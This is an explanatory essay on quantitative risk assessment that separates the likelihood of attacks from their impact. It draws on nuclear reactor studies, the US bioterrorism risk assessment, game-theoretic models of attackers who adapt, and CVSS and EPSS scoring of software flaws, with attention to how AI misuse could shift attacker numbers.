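# Estimating the likelihood of an attack separately from its impact, including attacks that use AI

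## What likelihood and impact mean, and what is lost when they are merged

Risk assessment means working out what harm might happen, how probable it is and how bad it would be, so that people can decide what to do about it. Engineers do it for reactors and aircraft, insurers for fires, and governments for terrorism and pandemics. AI companies and outside researchers have recently begun to do it for attacks in which someone uses an AI system to help write malicious software or make a pathogen. In all these fields, risk means likelihood and impact considered together. Likelihood is the probability that an event happens within a stated period, or how often it happens per year. Impact, which many documents call severity or consequence, is how much harm the event does if it happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit.

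Many frameworks rate only the impact of an attack and call the result its risk. Their focus on impact is understandable, because an economist can estimate what a long blackout would cost, but nobody can look up how many people will try to cause one next year. Leaving out likelihood matters more when attackers can use AI. AI can raise the impact of an attack, but it can also let more people carry one out, and it may change how many want to. An estimate of the damage from one successful attack reflects neither of the last two changes.

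### The three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition of risk. It breaks the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each set of answers forms a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. The risk is the full list of triplets. The nuclear industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still use this definition, according to the National Research Council's *Appendix I* (2014).

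Without the likelihood, p, only a list of scenarios and their damages remains, which Kaplan and Garrick called a hazard. Their example is the ocean. The hazard is the same for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of early reactor studies stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list. They gave it a probability using the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. The category matters for AI because some of the worry is about attacks nobody has seen.

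### Frequency, probability and conditions

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguished several ways of expressing likelihood. For events that repeat, such as phishing emails, the natural measure is a frequency, such as the number per year. For a one-off event, such as a mission to Mars, it is a probability, meaning a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Kaplan preferred to combine the two. An analyst who does not know how often an event happens can still say how confident they are that its frequency lies in a given range. For example, a 90% interval is a range that the analyst is 90% confident contains the true value.

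Frequency and probability are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal for rare events. They diverge as events become more common or the period gets longer. If attacks arrive independently at a steady average rate of f per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft). At a rate of 0.1 a year, that probability is 9.5% for one year and 63% for ten, so a likelihood means very little without a stated period. At 12 a year, the probability of at least one attack in a year is practically 1 and stays there if the rate doubles, so it doesn't show that attacks have become twice as frequent.

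Attacks may also not be independent of each other. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the damage from only the first large attack in a year, because that attack might lead everyone to improve their defences or might inspire copycats.

Most attacks take several steps, so estimating their likelihood involves conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network. Once in, the attacker has a 50% chance of reaching the backups, and after reaching them, a 40% chance of destroying them. The whole attack has a 6% chance of success (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). The 50% applies only to attackers who are already in the network. Of all attackers who try, only 15% reach the backups. An analyst who used that figure in place of the 50% would count the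 first obstacle twice and get 1.8%.

### Expected annual loss, and the curve behind it

Expected annual loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability in a year multiplied by its impact. Because it has a unit, such as dollars or deaths per year, it can be used to compare very different things. *Expected Annual Loss*, published by the US emergency agency FEMA, describes the agency's measure for natural hazards and gives the formula as exposure times yearly frequency times a loss ratio drawn from past events.

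The expected loss is an average, and often no actual year matches it. Halstead and Righetti give the example of an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, but about four years in five would cost nothing and the other would cost $10 billion, five times the average.

In an invented example, attack A has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 million, while attack B has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost $1 billion.

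| | Probability in a year | Impact | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Attack B | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Attack B, if AI makes it twenty times likelier | 1 in 500 | $1 billion | $2 million |

B ranks first by impact, by a factor of a hundred, but A ranks first by expected loss, by a factor of ten. If AI then makes B twenty times more likely, B's expected loss rises to $2 million and B ranks first by that measure too, though neither attack's impact has changed. Any rise of more than tenfold in B's likelihood would reverse the order. A ranking by impact alone would not show this change, because B would be first both before and after.

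Expected loss does better here, but it can be the same for very different risks. Together the two attacks cost an expected $1.1 million a year at the start and $3 million once AI has made B more likely. The total would also reach $3 million if B stayed as it was and A's yearly probability rose from 10% to 29%. A business would then lose $10 million every three or four years on average, which it can budget for. When B becomes more likely instead, the business faces a 1 in 500 chance each year of a loss that most businesses would not survive.

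Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason, and preferred to say that risk is "probability and consequence". They replaced the product with a curve. The horizontal axis is the size of the loss, and the height of the curve at each point is the probability of a loss at least that large. For A and B together, the curve is at about 10% for losses of $10 million or more and at 0.01% for $1 billion. When AI makes B twenty times as likely, the left end barely moves (10.0% becomes 10.2%) while the right end rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. When A becomes more common instead, the left end rises and the right end doesn't change, even though the expected loss is the same in both cases. Kaplan and Garrick also asked for a family of curves, to show how unsure the analyst is about where the true one lies.

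Expected loss is still useful. A government or large insurer that faces thousands of unrelated risks will have losses close to the average, and it needs a common unit for deciding where to spend the next dollar. Problems arise when analysts publish only the product of likelihood and impact.

### How the two parts get merged

The crudest way to merge likelihood and impact is to score only impact and label the score "risk". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, such a score describes a hazard. Something similar can happen with capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research group SaferAI, that these thresholds measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk, and not the risk itself.

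Planning on the worst case alone is more defensible, but it ignores how likely that case is. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 two computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. They think worst-case versions, with modest changes to the code, could have cost on the order of $100 billion. That figure is the right one for deciding how much recovery capacity a country might need, but deciding how much to spend on prevention also requires the likelihood. A $100 billion attack has an expected loss of $1 billion a year if its annual chance is 1 in 100, and $10 million a year if it is 1 in 10,000.

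A planner who declines to name a likelihood for an attack still acts on one. Spending $50 million a year to rule out a $100 billion loss pays for itself, on average, only if the loss had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. Defenders of worst-case planning object that for an attack with little or no history any likelihood is a guess, and that a made-up number is worse than none. They are partly right, and Halstead and Righetti concede that numbers can convey more confidence than the evidence supports. But writing the number down lets other people dispute it. Murray and colleagues add that anyone can check a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages against what happens, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is very hard to prove wrong.

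Merging is hardest to spot when analysts estimate both likelihood and impact but report only a combined score. Risk matrices, the grids with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, show both until someone replaces the position on the grid with a single rating. After that, a reader who sees the score go up cannot tell whether attacks have become more common or more harmful, and the remedies are different. Multiplying the two causes another problem when the estimated frequency is zero. FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* warns that a small area with no recorded occurrence of a hazard would get a frequency of zero, and therefore a risk score of zero, however much is exposed to the hazard. A base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past) taken straight from the record would likewise give a risk score of zero to a kind of attack that has never happened.

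### Taking the likelihood of an attack apart

For floods, a long record can supply the frequency. A deliberate attack needs a person who decides to do it, and researchers usually estimate its likelihood by splitting it into factors:

successful attacks per year = number of able actors × share willing to attack that year × attempts per willing actor × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first factor is capability, whether an attacker could carry out the attack if they tried, and the next is willingness, whether they would try if they could. Published models divide likelihood into different factors. Murray and colleagues count the actors who attack and the attempts each makes in a year, because AI might both draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts with the number of people who have relevant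 training, then asks what share could make a virus and what share of those would try. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into classes, from hobbyists to leading states, and multiply the probability that a class is capable by the probability that at least one member of it is willing. They later wrote that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better, since the probability of "at least one" depends on how many members a class has. To combine the classes, they multiply together the probabilities that each one does not attack and subtract the result from 1. Two classes that each have a 20% chance of attacking in a year give a combined chance of 36%, not 40%, because adding the two would double-count the years in which both attack.

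Attack B shows why the split is useful. Suppose its likelihood of 1 in 10,000 comes from 1,000 people able to attempt it, of whom 1 in 100,000 is willing in a given year, with one attempt each and a 1% chance of success. Now suppose AI raises the number of able people to 10,000 and doubles the chance of success to 2%. The likelihood rises twentyfold and B overtakes A, as before. The twentyfold rise depends on the 9,000 newcomers being as willing as the original 1,000. If they are only a tenth as willing, the likelihood rises less than fourfold, B's expected loss is $380,000, and A still ranks higher. AI has the same effect on capability in both cases, so the ranking depends on how willing the newcomers are, which no test of an AI model can measure.

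Analysts have to judge how finely to split an estimate. Narrow questions are easier for an expert to answer, and they show where two experts disagree. But every extra factor adds an assumption, and a chain of specific steps will miss other routes to the same outcome that an expert might have implicitly included when answering the broad question. Halstead and Righetti keep their model to three factors per class for similar reasons.

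However risk is split into factors, each factor is uncertain, and researchers commonly use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertain the result is. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The analyst turns these into a distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value is. A computer then draws a random value from each factor's distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The products form a distribution for the result, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% interval. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, would give a far wider range, because independent factors seldom all come out high at once. For example, if four factors are each uncertain by tenfold either way, their high values multiply to 10,000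 times the best guess, while the upper end of the simulated 90% interval is about 100 times the best guess (if the uncertainties are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale).

The results tend to be lopsided, with a few very large products pulling up the average. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran such a simulation on experts' estimates for one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. The mean loss was above the range that held the middle half of the results. Two reports of the same simulation can therefore seem to disagree if one gives only the mean and the other only the median. The results are also limited by whatever the model leaves out. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges probably understate the most extreme losses, and that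 they do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually works.

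## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and attackers who adapt

The practice of breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each comes largely from nuclear engineering. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to bioterrorism, to work out which biological attacks the country should worry about most. The method already had a mixed record with reactors. Terrorism adds another problem, because attackers can look at the defences and attack something else.

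### Estimating an accident that had never happened

American officials first studied reactor accidents by impact alone. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the worst damage an accident at a large reactor could do, because Congress was considering a compensation law and wanted an upper limit. The laboratory gave little attention to probability because no commercial plant was running yet and engineers had no good way to predict how often complicated safety systems would fail.

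In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked for probabilities as well. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of about 60 people for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their work in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which many people still call WASH-1400, its document number.

By then, US reactors of the relevant type had run for a combined 200 years without a meltdown. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, but the true rate could still have been 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. To narrow the range, Rasmussen's team had to use failure data on parts such as pumps and valves, which had failed often enough to provide it.

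They did this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. An illustrative tree in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) has five safety functions after the pipe break, which gives 32 paths. The engineers cut these to 12 by removing branches that made no physical difference. For example, if the emergency cooling fails in the first minutes, the core melts whether or not the long-term cooling works.

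A smaller tree with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a pipe bursts once every 1,000 reactor-years. After a burst, the electricity supply fails 1 time in 1,000, which makes cooling impossible. If the electricity stays on, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100.

| Path after the pipe bursts | Probability per reactor per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity fails | 1 in 1,000,000 | Core melts |
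| Electricity works, cooling fails | About 1 in 100,000 | Core melts |
| Both work | About 1 in 1,000 | Core stays intact |

Adding the two paths that end in a meltdown gives about 1 in 91,000 per reactor per year.

The 1 in 100 for emergency cooling would come from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose the system has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 400, or 0.25%. But both also need the same electronic signal to start, and it fails to arrive 0.75% of the time. The system fails if both pumps fail or the signal does, so its total failure rate is about 1%. Adding a third pump would lower that only to 0.76%. An analyst who overlooked the signal would estimate the failure rate at 0.25%, a quarter of the true figure. Engineers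 call a fault like this a common cause, and real plants had them. In one type of reactor, for example, three emergency water systems drew on the same tank.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 300 times lower than the operating record could confirm. For the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. They put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people at 1 in a million for all 100 plants, and noted in the executive summary that a meteorite was about as likely to kill that many people. They estimated that their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

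Critics attacked these numbers, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow. Data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had badly handled common causes of failure, such as an earthquake that shakes a whole plant at once. The reviewers doubted the team's conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk. The team had also given no credit to operators who improvise in an emergency, which pushed the estimate too high.

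One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience. Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had worked on the original study, took a more favourable view of reactors in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It concluded that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error ranges were 13 times too narrow. Both sides thought Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, though they disagreed about the direction of the error.

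In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission was withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary and did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. Rasmussen's team had named both as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was neglecting them. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with rescuing the method, which is now a major part of how the commission regulates.

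One accident can't validate a ranking of causes. Still, engineers had learned something useful from the ranking about where to look, while the total remained in dispute. That is a reasonable argument for using event trees even when their final numbers are poor, but it holds only if the ranking doesn't change while engineers act on it.

### The same tree with terrorists in it

A presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats regularly. The department finished its first assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October, according to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its analysts built an event tree for a biological attack. The branches covered who the attackers were, which pathogen and target they chose, how they obtained, produced and released the pathogen, and whether the authorities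 stopped them. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, and the analysts used simulations to estimate casualties.

Reactor engineers had adapted event trees from the decision trees used in business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1975 that they changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions. A terrorist attack consists mostly of decisions, but the department assigned a probability to a terrorist's choice of pathogen just as reactor engineers assigned one to a pump's failure to start.

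The department also used a simpler formula, particularly for protecting infrastructure:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the impact of a successful attack. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives the likelihood of a successful attack. Threat combines capability and willingness in one number, so an analyst who raises it because of AI has to say separately whether more people are able to attack or more people want to.

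In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula as a guide to spending, partly because the three terms can depend on each other, and scoring them separately can then rank targets in the wrong order. Suppose each of two chemical stores has a 1% chance of an attempted break-in this year. At the first store, guards are on duty half the nights, and an intruder always fails on those nights and always succeeds on the others. At the second, an intruder has a 60% chance of succeeding on any night. An inspector who tests both stores on random nights would score their vulnerability at 50% and 60%, and the formula would put the second store at greater risk (0.6% against 0.5%). But a patient intruder would watch the first store and come when the guards are away, so the first store's true risk of a successful break-in is 1%.

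Defenders of the formula could answer that the inspector has misapplied it. Vulnerability means the chance of success on the nights when intruders come, which is 100% at the first store, and with that figure the formula is correct by definition. But nobody can measure vulnerability in that sense by examining the building alone, because the analyst also has to know how the intruder decides when to come.

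The National Research Council twice reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's work on bioterrorism risk. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the department had not treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had fixed these problems. The department replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which let it decide which recommendations qualified.

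Congress then asked for a wider review, which the National Research Council published in 2010 as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The committee distinguished the department's general idea of risk from the many ways its offices had applied it. It found the methods adequate for natural disasters but not yet for terrorism. It recommended keeping threat, vulnerability and consequence but writing Risk = f(T, V, C) instead of multiplying the three. Analysts must then work out how risk depends on them, and can allow for the possibility that threat depends on vulnerability. The committee also told the department to build up its expertise in social science.

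### Why an attacker is different from a pump

An attacker may become more likely to strike one target because defenders have strengthened another. A pump's chance of failure does not depend on how many other pumps there are, and it does not rise because engineers have strengthened the valve next to it.

Suppose a terrorist group plans to attack one of two stadiums and wants to kill as many people as possible. A successful attack on either would kill 1,000. Without extra security, an attack would succeed 50% of the time at stadium A and 40% of the time at stadium B. The government can afford enough security to reduce the chance of success by a total of 40 percentage points, either all at one stadium or split between the two.

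| Where the security goes | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Expected deaths if the group always attacks A | Expected deaths if the group picks the easier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 40% | 500 | 500 |
| All at A | 10% | 40% | 100 | 400 |
| Half at each | 30% | 20% | 300 | 300 |
| Five-eighths at A | 25% | 25% | 250 | 250 |

An analyst who correctly predicts that the group will attack stadium A if nothing changes would put all the security there and expect to save 400 lives. The group would then attack stadium B instead, and the security would save only 100. The best plan makes both stadiums equally unattractive to the group and saves 250. The probability of an attack on A depends partly on the government's decision. It is 100% before the government acts and 0% after it puts all the security there, so no single estimate of the threat could be right under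 every plan.

The example also shows how deterrence works. If the group won't try anything with less than a 30% chance of success, the plan in the last row prevents the attack. Putting everything at A does not, because an attack on B would still have a 40% chance of success. An analyst who holds the probability of attack fixed will overestimate a defence's value by missing target-switching and underestimate it by missing deterrence.

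Enders and Sandler (1993) found some evidence of switching in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. But how much attackers switch will vary. Someone with a grudge against one building may have no alternative target. Location matters less to an attacker who wants a contagious disease to spread everywhere, as in models of lone attackers who use AI to cause an epidemic. That attacker can still switch from a pathogen with a vaccine to one without, though.

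Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even one drawn at random.

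### What the attacker can find out

Secrecy does not solve the problem, because an attacker may learn things that the defender's analysts don't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has two plans. Both sides believe at first that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or cut the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, not about the number of deaths.

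On these facts the attacker chooses B, so the defender should guard heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. In this case, guarding heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths based on Brown and Cox's figures. In its last row, an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

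| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the light defence against both, which never does worse than 144,000. If the attacker can find out nothing, however, it leads to 60,000 more deaths on average than guarding against B. A defender who considers only the first two rows, and thinks them equally likely, would still do better on average by guarding against B. The light defence does better on average only if the chance that the attacker can check plan B is above 62.5%. The defender therefore still needs to estimate a probability, but it is now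 about what the attacker can learn, which may be easier to judge.

Brown and Cox make a claim about the last row that I'd expect many readers to misread, and it matters for AI.

They describe it as the case with the lowest risk to the defender, because there is a 28% chance that the attacker finds that neither plan would work and does nothing. Attempts become rarer, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can find out nothing. An AI system that helped attackers discard plans that wouldn't work could have the same effect, and an analyst who counted only attempts would think the threat had fallen.

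Past records can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox invent a history in which attacks of type A succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46%) and attacks of type B 110 times out of 1,011 (11%). A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. The attackers, however, know which of their members carried out each attack:

| | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
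| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. It looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If better defences against A led everyone to switch to B, and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The 91% figure comes from only 11 attacks, which the elite may have chosen because they were unusually easy, so Brown and Cox are too confident when they call the attackers' view unequivocal. Their warning about base rates still holds, because a past success rate reflects who was attacking as well as how hard the attack was, and AI could change who attacks.

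### The replies

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Ezell and colleagues regard expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, but not a complete account of it. They also argue that terrorism needs no special kind of probability, because every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake, depends on what the person estimating it knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with such small examples would work on real problems.

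In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also disputed Ezell's evidence that conflict can be forecast. Ezell had cited a crisis-warning project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. A review of the project found that a crude model could come close to those targets using little more than recent conflict, population and mountainous terrain. Such a model does well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next. A model that only projected the recent past forward would miss every new outbreak of conflict, and it would miss a new kind of attack for the same reason.

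The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In Brown and Cox's own example, the 60% chance that the attacker chooses B is a probability based on what the defender knows. Unlike the department's estimates, it comes from an explicit account of what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible and want more of it. They object to asking experts for the attack probability directly and hoping that they have done the modelling in their heads. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they summarise as showing that experts predict political events slightly worse than chance. That research covered political forecasts in general, so it gives good reason to test experts on terrorism but doesn't settle how well they would do.

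Game-theoretic models include the attacker's choice in the calculation. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends a two-level calculation. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the best result. The five-eighths plan for the stadiums comes from a calculation of this kind. The analyst has to know what the attacker wants, what it can see and how carefully it chooses. If the group cared more about the fame of stadium A than about the number of deaths, the same plan would leave A under-protected. The calculation also assumes that a group has already decided to attack, so it can help predict where an attack will happen but not how many such groups there will be next year.

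### Deciding without a good estimate

Break-even analysis generalises the earlier calculation about spending $50 million a year to rule out a $100 billion loss. Decision-makers need only judge whether the real likelihood is above or below the level at which a defence pays for itself:

break-even likelihood per year = yearly cost of the defence ÷ (impact of the attack × share of the expected loss that the defence removes)

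For example, a programme that costs $20 million a year and would halve the expected loss from a $10 billion attack pays for itself if the attack has at least a 1 in 250 chance of happening each year. Experts might give very different estimates of that chance but all put it above 1 in 250, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

Attackers who adapt also complicate the break-even calculation. If they switch to other targets in response to the programme, and the new attacks cancel 60% of its benefit, the programme removes only 20% of the expected loss and the break-even likelihood rises to 1 in 100. Defences that work wherever an attack happens lose less of their benefit when attackers switch. For this reason, Brown and Cox favour spending on resilience, the ability of a system such as a power grid to keep working or recover quickly. For biological attacks, a vaccine against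 one pathogen may send attackers to another, while better hospital capacity would help against both.

Break-even analysis is harder to use when the impact is very large. If the attack in the example would cost $1 trillion, the programme would be worth buying at any likelihood above 1 in 25,000 a year. Few people could say with confidence whether the true likelihood is above or below that, and almost any cheap defence would look worthwhile as long as nobody could rule the attack out.

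Some specialists doubt that analysts can make more than a rough, partly numerical judgement about rare attacks. Aven and Renn (2009), in *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that analysts assessing terrorism risk should go beyond probabilities and expected values, using scenarios and describing qualitatively what they don't know. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, was more sceptical in *Rare Events* (2009). It concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts a kind of event that has never happened, and that governments cannot rely on unvalidated models.

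In 1978, Lewis and colleagues gave more practical advice about reactors. They wrote that where data are thin, engineers can still use trees to work out how an accident might unfold, and should bound the probabilities where they can and state the limits of their knowledge. Such bounds work well with break-even analysis, because a planner who knows that the likelihood of an attack is below 1 in 1,000 can already reject a defence that is worth its cost only if the likelihood is at least 1 in 250.

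Such bounds often come from a record with few or no events, and they hold only while conditions stay the same. Rasmussen's team warned readers not to multiply its figure for one reactor by 1,000 to get the risk in the year 2000, because the reactors of 2000 would differ from the ones it had studied. The team expected the newer reactors to be safer, but biological attacks could become more likely. If AI enables many more people to make a dangerous pathogen, the record from decades when few people could do so puts only a weak limit on the likelihood of an attack.

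## Software flaws scored for severity and for the chance of exploitation

Unlike bioterrorist attacks, which have no long record to learn from, computer break-ins happen every day, and security companies record how attackers carry them out. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cited evidence of attacks on around 12,000 different software flaws every month. With that much data, analysts can estimate likelihood from past attacks, check the estimate against later ones, and see how accurate it remains as AI changes the way attackers work.

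A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to run their own commands on someone else's machine. Each published flaw gets an identifier in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the software's maker usually releases a patch to fix it. Patches take time to test and install, so organisations have to choose which flaws to fix first. They typically fix about 16% of their flaws in a month, while attackers use about 5% of all known flaws, according to Cyber Security News' *NIST Proposes Security Metric to Determine Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025). On those figures, most organisations could fix every flaw that attackers use if they could identify them.

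### A severity score that became a patching rule

Most organisations have chosen which software flaws to fix first by their severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been the default for over a decade, according to security researchers at Cisco Talos. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it.

The CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10. An assessor works it out by answering set questions, summarised by the SANS Internet Storm Center, about how complex exploitation is, what privileges the attacker needs, and what a successful attack would do to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* treats the answers as properties of the flaw that are constant over time and across users. A flaw's base score therefore doesn't change when criminals start using it. The score covers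 impact and one part of likelihood, which is how easily an attempt would succeed, but not whether anyone will try.

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the main public database of software flaws, states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk".

Organisations used the CVSS base score as a measure of risk, although it isn't one. The score was convenient because it was free and available for nearly every flaw. CVSS has further metrics for current threats and for the user's own systems, but somebody has to fill them in, and public databases usually showed only the base score, as CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What’s New in Version 4.0* explains. FIRST listed overreliance on base scores for risk analysis among the problems it wanted version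 4.0 to fix, according to Trend Micro's *What Is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System)?*. The new version labels a base score "CVSS-B" so that readers can see that the other metrics are missing.

A typical rule is to patch every flaw that scores 7 or more for severity. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that this can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws. Most of the effort goes to flaws that nobody will attack.

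### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the real world within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists inputs that include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions of it online and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. A machine-learning model weights these inputs based on past attacks. FIRST publishes new scores every day.

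EPSS doesn't measure impact, and it estimates the probability of an attack on anyone, anywhere. Suppose a flaw has a score of 40%, and attackers who exploit this kind of flaw reach about 1 in 50 of the firms that have it. The average firm's chance of an attack through that flaw is then 0.8%. A firm also can't calculate its expected loss by multiplying EPSS by CVSS, because a CVSS score has no unit, and a flaw scored 10 doesn't necessarily do twice the damage of one scored 5. The firm has to estimate how much money it would lose from a break-in through the affected machine.

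To test EPSS, its developers take the scores from one day, wait 30 days, and check which flaws attackers exploited in that time. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes one such test, which used the scores from 1 February 2025. The model must use only information available on the scoring date. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) explains that people write about a flaw online once attacks on it begin, so a model that includes those later posts would already have evidence of the attacks it is supposed to predict.

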